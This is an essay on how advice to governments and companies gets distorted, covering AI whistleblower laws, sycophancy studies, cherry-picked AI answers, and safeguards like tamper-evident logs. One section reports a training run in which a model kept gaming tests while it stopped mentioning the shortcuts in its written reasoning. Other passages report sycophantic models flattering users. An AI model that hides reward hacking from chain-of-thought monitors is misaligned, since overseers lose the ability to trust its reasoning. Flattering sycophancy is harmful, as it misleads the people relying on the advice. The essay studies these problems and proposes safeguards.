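California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report safety concerns at companies developing the largest AI models. It covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific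 and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This is broadly a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The company may not punish an employee for such a report or forbid it by contract. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly pass the reports to their directors, which partly addresses the problem Toner described.

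SB 53 would have helped little in the cases above. Robinson probably had the right kind of job, but the law does not protect publishing a magazine essay, and a broken culture does not count as a specific danger. The economists studied employment, which falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. METR's staff are not Anthropic employees, so the law's employee protections would not cover them. An Anthropic safety researcher who objected to the August report would have had a better claim to protection, because the law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A court would have to decide whether "not yet by a factor of 2" is such a statement.

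The law also lets a company redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the safety documents it must publish, but the company must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. These rules do not cover reports that METR publishes, so METR had to negotiate its own right to disclose the redactions.

The European Union's protection is broader in most respects. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. They can go straight to a regulator, and the EU's AI Office has a secure channel for anonymous reports. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. But the directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law, so it may not cover a report about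 a lawful decision that seems reckless. It is also unclear how much the directive would help someone whom a Californian company fires in San Francisco.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Workers at listed companies who report securities fraud have protection, which could become relevant as AI companies sell shares and describe their safety thresholds to investors. Those rules don't cover workers who report a danger when no shareholder has been misled. In May 2025, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would fill much of the gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law, and would stop companies from using contracts to waive that protection. The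 bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

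## How an AI adviser's warnings can be bent

In the cases so far, people both wrote the warnings and softened or buried them. AI models now supply some of the advice that officials and executives read, and whoever controls a model can do things to it that would be hard or impossible to do to a person.

By early 2025 the US State Department had the chatbot StateChat, the Defense Department had NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, and OpenAI was offering ChatGPT Gov to government agencies. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* describes these tools as assistants that summarise data and write text. Even summarising can distort expert advice, as it did when a summary left out the caveats about Iraq's weapons. The Defense Department was also pursuing AI for decision support and scenario planning.

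A 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and personnel leaders, cited in TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. AI companies also rely on their own models. If METR's assessment is right, Anthropic's models contribute a great deal to its research. Public sources describe these tools much better than they describe the advice leaders got from them, so most of the evidence on how that advice can go wrong comes from experiments.

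### Choosing the model and its instructions

The simplest way for decision-makers to get the advice they want is to buy a model that tends to give it. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a study by CSIS and the data company Scale AI, tested how much models differ. It gave seven models 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void and its neighbour insists that the treaty stands. The model must recommend either accepting this or rushing troops into the disputed area. Substituting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

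Three of the models (Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B) recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven showed some bias by country, and often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. These results show that a government's choice of supplier can influence how aggressive the advice it receives is. Because the scenarios have no agreed right answers, the results cannot show which model was biased and which was sensible. The models date from 2024, so the ranking is no guide to current products.

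An official who wants a hawkish adviser could therefore choose a model that gives hawkish answers. Rovner's manipulation-by-appointment works the same way with people, but a prime minister choosing an intelligence chief has to guess from the candidate's career what he will say, and may guess wrong. An official choosing between models can put next month's question to all of them and buy the one that gives the preferred answer. The purchasing records may list only price and security as reasons for the choice.

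The buyer can also write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anyone asks it a question. Suppose a ministry tells its planning assistant to concentrate on delivering the minister's priorities and to list only risks that staff can fix this year. A model trained to refuse deception might still comply, because neither instruction requires it to lie. Philip Cooney had to edit climate reports one at a time, whereas a system prompt affects every draft from the start. Readers of the finished memo usually don't see the prompt.

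Controlling what a model can read may work just as well. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports on an experiment in the last week of Japan's February 2026 general election campaign. Researchers described voters to five models from three companies and asked which party each voter should support. For voters with left-leaning views, the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which the researchers attribute to the sources the models could access. A ministry could deliberately produce a similar effect by connecting its assistant to its own reports but not its auditors', and could still truthfully say it had never tampered with the model.

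### Telling the model what you think

A leader can also distort advice without meaning to. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, sees a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases and return their own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Her argument resembles Prendergast's account of yes-men, in which a worker studies the boss's opinion instead of the problem. An AI often has less to work out than that worker, because people often type their opinion into the prompt.

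The risk depends on how sycophantic models are, or how far they agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In the best-known measurement, published in *Science* in 2026, researchers gave 11 models about 3,000 general requests for advice and 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did on these two sets. On a third set, thousands of statements describing harmful conduct, the models endorsed the conduct 47% of the time.

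The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people endorsed the user in 39% of the general questions and in none of the Reddit cases, the latter because of how the team had chosen the posts. The models' rates were 47 and 51 points higher, respectively. These rates leave out answers that took no explicit side. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to general questions counted, so the models were less uniformly flattering than the 49% suggests.

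The researchers also ran experiments in which more than 2,400 people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a franker one. People who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. In the preprint's live conversations, their confidence that they were right was about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to use it again, yet people rated both models equally objective.

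That last result matters most for governments, because a minister who tries several assistants and keeps the one that seems most helpful may pick the most flattering without noticing. Developers have little commercial reason to discourage this, though they have some. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively agreeable, and said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

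Sycophancy varies a lot by subject, however, so findings about quarrels between friends may not apply to troop estimates. Anthropic examined conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of them, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. None of these figures measures sycophancy about budget forecasts or war plans.

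*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, is more directly useful because it isolates the effect of phrasing. It took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine and wrote each in 11 versions, including a neutral question, a plain statement, a belief and a firm conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the 440 prompts, and two of those models graded the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

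Answers scored close to zero for sycophancy when the user asked about a claim, and 24 percentage points higher when the user asserted it. Scores also rose with the user's certainty, from plain statements to beliefs to convictions, and were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

Part of the 24-point gap is built into the measure, because a neutral question gives a model no opinion to agree with. The effect of certainty is harder to explain this way, since every assertion contains an opinion. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found the same pattern in six models with a different method, measuring how far a model's agreement shifts when the wording favors one side and then the other.

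A leader who has publicly committed to a policy, as in Rovner's oversell model, is likely to sound certain and so to get the least resistance from an AI adviser. Telling the AI to be frank is only a partial solution. In the British study it worked less well than turning the assertion into a question, and Bhalla and Gligorić found that it could backfire.

Newer models may be better. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the British tests. All the models did better on medical topics than on hobbies, perhaps because developers had worked harder on subjects where bad advice is dangerous.

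### Asking again

When Joe Kent told the intelligence council to "rethink" its assessment of Venezuela, the analysts remembered what they had written, and his emails leaked. An official who dislikes an AI model's answer can open a new conversation and ask again, which costs very little. Unless the software carries over earlier conversations, the model produces the second answer without access to the first.

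Suppose that a model warns of a danger in 80% of independent runs. The chance that all ten runs contain the warning is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

so there is an 89% chance that at least one does not. On average, an official would need only five attempts to get an answer without the warning, and could then cite that answer alone, as with one favourable study out of five.

Real runs are not fully independent, though. A model's answers vary because the software picks words partly at random, but every run uses the same trained model, and usually the same prompt and documents. All ten runs may therefore mention a danger that a document makes obvious, or miss one because the model lacks a crucial fact. A warning rate of 80% measured across many questions could hide big differences between questions.

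| How the model reaches an average of 80% | No warning in one run | At least one of three runs without a warning | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns 80% of the time on every question | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| Always warns on half the questions, 60% of the time on the rest | 20% | 39% | 50% |
| Always warns on four fifths of the questions, never on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, asking again achieves nothing, because the official gets a reassuring answer either on the first try or never. Most real questions probably fall between the first row and the last.

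An official who keeps getting warnings from an AI model can reword the prompt. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models recommended inconsistent courses of action in wargames when prompts were reworded but kept a similar meaning. They had at least two people check each of their own scenarios for language that might push a model towards one answer. Someone determined to get rid of a warning could look for such language and use it, or try a different company's model, which is less likely to make the same mistakes.

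People should also be cautious about alarming results, because repeated warnings from one model are not independent. Ten of them are much weaker evidence than warnings from ten experts who worked separately.

### Passing the advice on

Few ministers will read a model's full answer, so somebody will shorten it or have a model do so. Senate investigators could ask the people behind the 2002 white paper on Iraq why each caveat was missing. But if an official asks a model for a hundred-word summary and it omits the caveats, perhaps nobody decided to remove them. The official can blame the word limit, and may be right. Investigators would find it hard to tell that official from one who tried several summaries and kept the most convenient.

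One possible safeguard is to put a human expert between the model and the minister. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how independent such an expert would be. They recruited 50 people who work in causal inference, the use of data to determine whether one thing, such as a policy, caused another. Each analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it.

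The analysis involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

They went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which may have been due to chance. But the earlier choices had already strongly influenced their recommendations. The agent's four randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time.

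When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The participants made no error by agreeing with the agent, since both options were defensible and they had no particular reason to distrust it. The sample of 50 people was also small. But an official could use a system prompt, instead of a coin toss, to decide which option the agent recommends. The minister would then receive a recommendation from a respected human expert who sincerely believed that nobody had influenced it. According to Rovner, this kind of endorsement is what leaders most want from their advisers.

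### Training a model to stay quiet

A developer, or an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, can also retrain the model. CSIS recommends that national security agencies tailor models to their strategic needs. One good reason to do so is to correct a tendency to recommend escalation. The same techniques could make a model less likely to give warnings that the agency dislikes. The agency could describe either change as fixing a bias, and an outsider with access only to the finished model would struggle to tell which one it had made.

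Google accidentally showed how training can stop a model from revealing bad behaviour without improving the behaviour itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Models also learn to take shortcuts in training, such as passing an automatic test without solving the problem it is meant to check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

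Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, so the shortcuts themselves apparently became more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

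If the 26% figure fairly reflects the increase in shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

This small run did not contribute to any product. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is evidence that the penalty made it stop mentioning them. One comparison is not conclusive, but Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

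The mistake is apparently easy to make. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar incidents at Anthropic (the CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning). It warns that the incidents give a misleading picture of how current models behave, and that later models could partly inherit the problem if developers train them on the affected reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading its models' reasoning.

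### How far this resembles self-censorship

The Google episode looks a lot like what happened at the Central Bank of Ireland, where managers discouraged gloomy assessments of the housing market. In both cases, penalising the message changed it without fixing the underlying problem.

The comparison is imperfect because Google's model left out its own misconduct, which is more like an employee hiding corner-cutting from the boss. The result suggests that a penalty could also suppress warnings about the outside world, but the run did not test this.

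The model's behavior can also be explained without supposing that it was afraid. An analyst who softens a draft usually knows what was in the first version, expects to be punished for it, and may say so years later, as Ireland's retired economists did. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model's internal numbers to make some outputs more likely and others less. It may leave no intact private opinion for an investigator to recover, although the model might still contain traces of the information.

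Self-censorship also has a wider effect when a developer trains it into a model, because it reaches everyone who uses the model rather than just the readers of one frightened economist's report.

In one way, withheld warnings are easier to deal with when the adviser is an AI. Google could compare two training runs to measure how much was withheld, which nobody can do for an intelligence agency.

### The case for an AI adviser

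An AI model has no promotion, pension or security clearance to lose. That is a considerable advantage if Pillar is right that most politicisation is self-censorship by analysts. A model can also repeat an unwelcome warning to every official who asks, throughout a long crisis, without tiring or giving up.

Sycophantic models can still be useful critics. In a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University working paper cited by TechTarget, a measurably sycophantic model moved people away from their starting positions on average. A sycophantic adviser may be better than no adviser, or than officials who are all afraid of the same minister.

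The best argument for using a model as an adviser is that an auditor can examine it in ways that would be impossible with a person. Dubois and colleagues did roughly the equivalent of asking a civil servant the same question in 11 different ways and wiping her memory after each answer. An auditor could take a minister's prompt, remove the minister's opinion and see whether a missing warning reappeared. The auditor could also run the original prompt a hundred times to see whether the answer the minister cited was typical. Both tests require the same version of the model, its system prompt and the documents it could read.

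A model's lack of a career is also a disadvantage, because it has no reputation to protect by objecting and ordinarily has nobody to tell except the person using it. Several of the earlier cases came to light because someone went against colleagues or kept a copy, as Rick Piltz did with the climate drafts and Christine Casey with the email to the CDC. If an official discards nine warnings from a model and keeps the tenth answer, there may be no witness.

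A large government customer that finds a model's warnings too gloomy can also complain to the company that sells it. The company, which could lose a lot of business, can retrain the model or write new instructions for it. The pressure that once fell on individual analysts would then fall on a few companies, and one that gave in could change the advice in many departments at once.

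## Which safeguards protected the advice

Anyone who relies on an AI adviser will need some protection against the people who control it. Governments have tried to protect human advisers for decades, with mixed results. The table shows separately whether each safeguard kept a report accurate, got it published and changed anyone's mind, because a safeguard can do one of these without another.

| Case | What happened to the advice | Main safeguard | Did the analysis stay intact? | Did the public learn of it? | Did the decision change? |
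|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons, 2002 | Public summaries dropped caveats and dissents | Recorded dissent | Partly | Mostly after the invasion | No |
| Venezuela, 2025 | Pressure to rewrite, then dismissals | Recorded dissent, analytic standards | Yes | Within about a month | No |
| White House climate edits, 2001–05 | Officials reworded or cut passages | Scientists' formal authority over the text | No | About two years later | No |
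| Energy Department climate panel, 2025 | Handpicked authors wrote a rival report | Law on balance and open meetings | Existing assessments did | Yes, but the panel's papers came late | No, only the stated reason |
| Irish property boom, 2004–07 | Managers softened reports | Central bank's legal independence | No | Mostly after the crash | No |
| British mini-budget, 2022 | Chancellor commissioned no forecast and sat on a draft | Independent forecaster | Yes | The offer after six days, the draft after ten months | Only after markets fell |
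| CDC reports, 2020 | Appointees sought edits and delays | Editorial independence, by custom | Mostly | Yes, with short delays | No clear effect |
| SAGE's lockdown advice, 2020 | Minutes stayed secret | Written minutes | Yes | After three weeks | Nearly six weeks later |
| US tests of AI models, 2026 | White House told testers to stop publishing | None with legal force | Unknown | No | Unknown |
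| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No known distortion | Company's release standards | Apparently | In outline | Yes |
| Anthropic's research speed, 2026 | Public report dropped a hedge | Outside review | In the private version | By November, with redactions | Company declared its threshold met |

The analysis survived more often than it changed a decision. A warning clearly stopped a plan in time only in the GPT-6.1 Astra case, and nobody is known to have tampered with that warning.

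The last column is a poor measure of how well a safeguard works, because leaders may properly overrule their advisers. A warning can also reach leaders undistorted and have no effect. Pielke's *The Politicization of Intelligence* quotes Robert Hutchings, who chaired the National Intelligence Council from 2003 to 2005. In 2004 the council reported that the insurgency in Iraq was spreading and that the American occupation was the cause. Hutchings recalls that no policymaker wanted to consider this, and no rule about drafting or publication could have made them do so.

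### Dissent, membership and tenure

Recorded dissent protected the text of the advice more than any other safeguard. It worked for the Venezuela memo despite Joe Kent's emails. On Iraq, it worked only for readers with a security clearance, because the public white paper obscured or omitted the dissents.

A dissent in a finished intelligence assessment is little help if a leader can bypass the assessment and publish the raw reports. Curlee, a sharp critic of the Trump administration, describes a recent example. In July 2026 the White House released raw intelligence to support the president's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the agencies' joint assessment had concluded that China did not intend to affect the election. One CIA note in the release had no date, no named office and no description of its sources. Curlee wants Congress to require an office and a date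 on every intelligence document the government releases. She would also make directors send Congress a written reason whenever they recall or substantially revise a finished paper.

Balanced membership worked reasonably well at the IPCC, where many governments nominate authors and none can fill a panel with its own allies. The US Energy Department filled a panel with its allies, and the federal law requiring balance did not stop it because the judge ruled only after the panel had finished. Balance also does not prevent a mistake that every member shares, such as the belief that Iraq had chemical weapons.

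Tenure is harder to judge as a safeguard. Tulsi Gabbard could and did dismiss the two leaders of the intelligence council, but they had already protected the text. In Britain, Richard Hughes of the OBR disclosed the rejected forecast and stayed in his post for three more years. Kwasi Kwarteng needed the Treasury Committee's approval to replace him. That rule may have helped, but it was barely tested, because Kwarteng lost his own job two weeks after the disclosure.

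The Central Bank of Ireland's legal independence did not protect its economists from their own managers. American intelligence officers are vulnerable in another way, because they cannot work without a security clearance. Curlee says an officer who loses their clearance in retaliation can appeal to a panel, but the head of the agency can ignore the panel's findings. She proposes making those findings binding.

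### Publication and timing

A duty to publish expert advice does much more good if the deadline falls before the decision. When Rachel Reeves gave her selective account of the public finances in November 2025, the OBR was due to publish its forecast three weeks later, which limited how long her account could be the only one available. The British government also published SAGE's minutes in 2020, but only after Boris Johnson had committed himself to a different policy.

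Control over when advice is published matters for the same reason. The CDC kept issuing its weekly report after Paul Alexander demanded that it stop, because its editors did not need his permission. In September 2022 the OBR could not publish a forecast unless Kwarteng requested one, a gap that Parliament has since narrowed.

Outside access to documents had very uneven results. Freedom of information requests produced the Venezuela memo quickly and the OBR's draft slowly, and the Energy Department's papers came too late for public comment. Leaks were often faster, but they depend on someone taking a serious personal risk.

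Inquiries come too late to change the decisions they examine. Sir John Chilcot, for example, reported 13 years after the invasion of Iraq. But inquiries can still improve later decisions, and the standards adopted after the Iraq inquiries improved the Venezuela memo. The congressional inquiry into the CDC settled less, because both parties quoted its evidence selectively.

### Budget forecasts in many countries

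A dozen cases can show how a safeguard works or fails, but not how much difference it usually makes. Budget forecasts are better for measuring that, because researchers can eventually compare every deficit forecast with the actual deficit.

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. They also overestimated growth, by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points. Frankel found that each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget balance by about half a percent of GDP, so over-optimism about growth would account for roughly 0.9 of the 1.5 points at three years. British and American budget forecasts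 were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP three years ahead, and both governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear.

Some of this bias is probably innocent. For many European countries the data run from 2001 to 2009, and few honest forecasters in 2006 expected the crash. Frankel also notes that a government may publish an ambitious forecast as a target. But the pattern is suspicious in the euro area, where the rules limit deficits to 3% of GDP. Judging governments by their plans under this limit gives them a reason to bend their forecasts. When output in a euro country was 1% above trend, its forecasts for two and three years ahead became about half a percent of GDP more optimistic. A follow-up, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, found that most euro countries that broke the limit kept predicting that they would soon be back under it.

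Chile's official forecasts avoided the bias towards optimism, even in booms. Since 2000, independent panels of experts have estimated the long-run trends on which its budget depends, and Frankel recommends that other countries copy them. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were also exceptions, with official forecasts that were on average too pessimistic.

Many countries have instead created fiscal councils, independent bodies like the OBR that make or check official forecasts. There were close to 40 by the end of 2015, about three times as many as a decade earlier. In EU countries, forecasts of the budget balance before interest payments were about 0.7% of GDP less optimistic in years with a council than in years without one. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and for shocks common to all of them, the estimate is about the same but too imprecise to rule out chance.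 The evidence on accuracy is a little stronger. With a council, the typical error in either direction was about one percentage point of GDP smaller.

*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) used a larger sample of 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Because countries created their councils in different years, the economists could compare changes in forecast accuracy before and after each council began. Growth forecasts improved within two years, and revenue and spending forecasts after four or five. The delay suggests that councils need time to build a reputation, or that governments need time to learn that a council will catch inaccurate forecasts.

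The main difficulty is that governments usually choose whether to have a council. *The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof, 2017) presents a model in which voters cannot directly see how competent their government is, and a council gives them a clearer view. In the model, a moderately unpopular government may welcome a council as a chance to prove itself, while a very popular one may prefer not to have one because it has more to lose if voters find out it is less competent than they thought.

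Countries with councils may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their forecasts. Comparing each country with its own past removes permanent differences, but not changes in a government's intentions. A new government that creates a council, as George Osborne's did in 2010, may have intended to forecast more honestly anyway, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the council.

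EU law reduces the problem by pressing members to have a fiscal council even if they don't want one. SUERF's *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes* notes that every member except Poland has one. But a reluctant government can set up a weak council. VoxEU's *Debunking fiscal alchemy* suggests judging from a council's design whether its founders wanted a real check or a smokescreen.

Formal independence may not be enough either. In *Fiscal forecast errors*, Merola and Pérez (2013) studied 15 European countries between 1999 and 2007 and found that forecasts by the European Commission and the OECD had absorbed some of the governments' political bias. Outside forecasters depend on governments for private information and cannot easily separate it from wishful thinking. Publicity seems to help. Beetsma, Busse and Germine found that budgets turned out better than projected where the media paid a lot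 of attention to a council that made or checked the growth forecast.

### What officials told RAND

Forecast errors give little evidence about the pressure on the analysts who made them. RAND's *Has Trust in the U.S. Intelligence Community Eroded?*, which the Pentagon sponsored, combined earlier research with interviews of eleven officials, most of them retired. The Intercept quotes the report's conclusion that policymakers most often bias assessments by trying to minimise the appearance of dissent, while agencies do so by censoring themselves.

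This fits Rovner's and Pillar's accounts, but it isn't independent confirmation, since RAND was summarising the literature to which both men had contributed.

In the interviews, one former official said that when the agencies were about to report Russian interference in an election, policymakers in Trump's first term insisted on adding something about another country, such as Iran. This could greatly weaken the statement about Russia without changing its wording. RAND also cites a 2015 survey at US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East. More than 65% of respondents believed that their analysis had been suppressed or distorted. But the possible causes included ordinary editorial disagreement, so the share who had faced political pressure was probably lower.

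Verdict's *Who Trusts the Intelligence Community* (2024) argues that the interviews contain nothing new and that RAND never measured whether trust had changed over time, the question in the title of RAND's report. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Intelligence Community’s Politicization* holds that, with "only manageable exceptions", the American process has resisted pressure since it began. RAND's eleven interviews cannot settle whether that is true, because they produced about a dozen examples from Trump's first term, but nobody has counted how many assessments in those years attracted no pressure.

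### How close should advisers be?

One former official told RAND that agencies get "tired of being bullied, then they withdraw". Analysts who withdraw keep their integrity but may lose their readers. Intelligence officers have argued about this problem since 1949.

In 1949 Sherman Kent, who had led analysts during the Second World War, published a book arguing that analysts should not work for policymakers. He had resigned from the State Department after it scattered his researchers among its policy bureaus. According to Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent thought good management could solve most of the problems that arose when analysts and policymakers worked closely together, but not the tendency to slant analysis towards what the boss wanted. He proposed keeping the two groups in separate organisations that talked constantly, and conceded that too much distance was a greater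 danger than too little.

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had worked briefly in intelligence, attacked Kent's book in a review. Kendall thought leaders needed to know what they could influence, but that Kent's analysts would treat the future as a tape "all printed up inside a machine". He wanted an analyst to identify, for example, what would decide whether Charles de Gaulle took power and which of those factors outsiders could affect, rather than predict that he would take power in six months. This requires discussing American policy, which Kent's approach did not allow.

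In *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (2020), Brown, a former intelligence officer, sides with Kendall. Brown argues that keeping analysts separate from policymakers has made the analysts easy to dismiss as academics, and that officials make most policy decisions without them. Brown also notes that doctors and lawyers work closely with clients and still give them bad news. The comparison is fair up to a point, but patients usually can't end a doctor's career, as an official might end an analyst's.

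Brown and Kent give opposite explanations for the mistaken 1962 estimate on missiles in Cuba, which Kent's estimating board wrote. Brown blames distance, because analysts outside the policy process did not appreciate how threatening American missiles in Turkey looked to Moscow. Davis's *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* describes lectures in which Kent blamed closeness, saying that nobody tested the analysts' assumption because the president's leading experts on the Soviet Union shared it. The case is weak evidence for either view, since a shared assumption can go untested however close analysts are to policymakers.

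Kent moved closer to his critics on warnings when he was older. He told students that a warning is incomplete until the recipient "hears, believes, and acts", although meeting with colleagues to discuss it could count as acting. Analysts tend to warn too often because they dread missing a disaster, and policymakers know this and discount what they hear. Kent mainly suggested that the two groups talk more.

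Some advisers have tried to keep their access to decision-makers by softening unwelcome findings. Rovner, in *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, argues that this seldom works. In 1969 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, changed published estimates of a Soviet missile to match the Nixon administration's claims, in order to protect his agency's influence. The White House increasingly excluded the agency anyway, and Helms lost his job in 1972. George Tenet helped to make the public case against Iraq, and the administration blamed his agency when no weapons turned up. Two cases are weak evidence, and advisers can suffer just as much for being candid, as the leaders of the intelligence council did in 2025. But an adviser who softens a warning is certain to weaken it and may lose access anyway.

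The other cases suggest that advisers' distance from government matters less than who controls the final text. The OBR and IPCC authors work closely with governments but can refuse changes that contradict their findings, whereas the economists in Dublin worked for a legally separate bank and had no such power. Kent's arrangement of separate control and frequent contact looks about right, provided the contact happens.

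### Suppression that nobody discovered

Almost every distortion in the table came to light because someone leaked, sued, investigated or was due to publish. An official who successfully buries a warning, or never commissions the advice, leaves no case to include. The cases therefore cannot show how often leaders distort advice or what share of attempts a safeguard prevents.

Counts of known scandals can make good safeguards look bad. Suppose agencies with strong record-keeping suppress 20 warnings, and the public eventually learns of 60% of them. Agencies with weak record-keeping suppress 40, and the public learns of 10%. The first group then has 12 known scandals and the second has four, so the better-protected agencies look three times as bad even though they suppressed half as many warnings.

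Deterrence is also invisible. If a chancellor quietly drops a tax cut because the OBR would publish its cost, there is no scandal and nobody credits the OBR.

All the distortions in the table happened in the United States, Britain or Ireland, where journalists and courts can often obtain official papers. Frankel's sample has a similar gap, since it includes only governments that publish their forecasts. Countries that publish nothing may have far worse problems, or may have fewer experts whose warnings could be ignored. Interviews and anonymous surveys can uncover some hidden cases, but only if people who know about the warning are willing to talk.

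## Applying the safeguards to AI advisers

Suppose a defence minister has announced the date on which three supply ships will sail through a strait that an enemy has mined, and the deputy minister wants cabinet to approve the plan. The deputy asks the department's AI adviser eight times whether the route will be clear by then, and each time it warns that the minesweepers are about a week behind. He then changes the system prompt so that the adviser treats the navy's timetable as settled, and the ninth answer contains no warning. He attaches that answer to the cabinet paper and writes, truthfully, that "AI analysis supports the planned date".

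The example is invented, but it requires no unusual software or skill. Each of the main safeguards for human advisers has an equivalent for AI advisers that might have stopped him.

| Safeguard for human advisers | Rule for an AI adviser | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Log every question and answer, and tell readers how many there were | Better than with people |
| Control of method | Disclose the system prompt, the model version and the documents it could read | Yes, but it is weak against retraining |
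| Recorded dissent | Have a second model or a team argue against the plan, and attach the result | Partly |
| Tenure | Put the system under someone outside the decision-maker's chain of command | Yes, but the operator needs the protection |
| Duty to explain | Give a written reason for overruling a serious warning | Yes, almost unchanged |

### Keeping every answer

An administrator can edit an ordinary log. In a tamper-evident log, the software gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that it computes from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

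fingerprint 3 = H(fingerprint 2, entry 3).

H is a hash function, a calculation for which nobody can practically find two texts that produce the same fingerprint. If the deputy deletes or rewords the third answer, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. He could recalculate the whole chain, so the department must also send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor can't learn anything about the entries from the fingerprints, so the method also suits secret advice.

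The cabinet gains little from a log that nobody reads, so the cabinet paper should state that the deputy asked nine times and that eight answers contained the warning. An auditor could check both numbers against the log in minutes.

The deputy can still try different wordings on his own phone until one removes the warning, then put that version to the official system once. The auditor could catch this by rerunning the logged question without the slanted wording.

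American federal agencies have no general duty to keep such a log. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create federal records, and answers that an agency never acts on are probably not records. In one of its examples, an employee asks some early questions for a white paper but then changes the paper's focus and never uses the answers, so there is no need to archive them.

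But the deputy's eight warnings could fit the same description, because he never circulated them or saved them in a departmental file. A lawyer could reply that he acted on them by changing the system prompt, and that agencies must document how they reach decisions. The National Archives mainly leaves each agency to decide whether such material counts as a record. Even if the warnings do, the agency might class them as "intermediary" records, which it can destroy once it has finished the document they contributed to.

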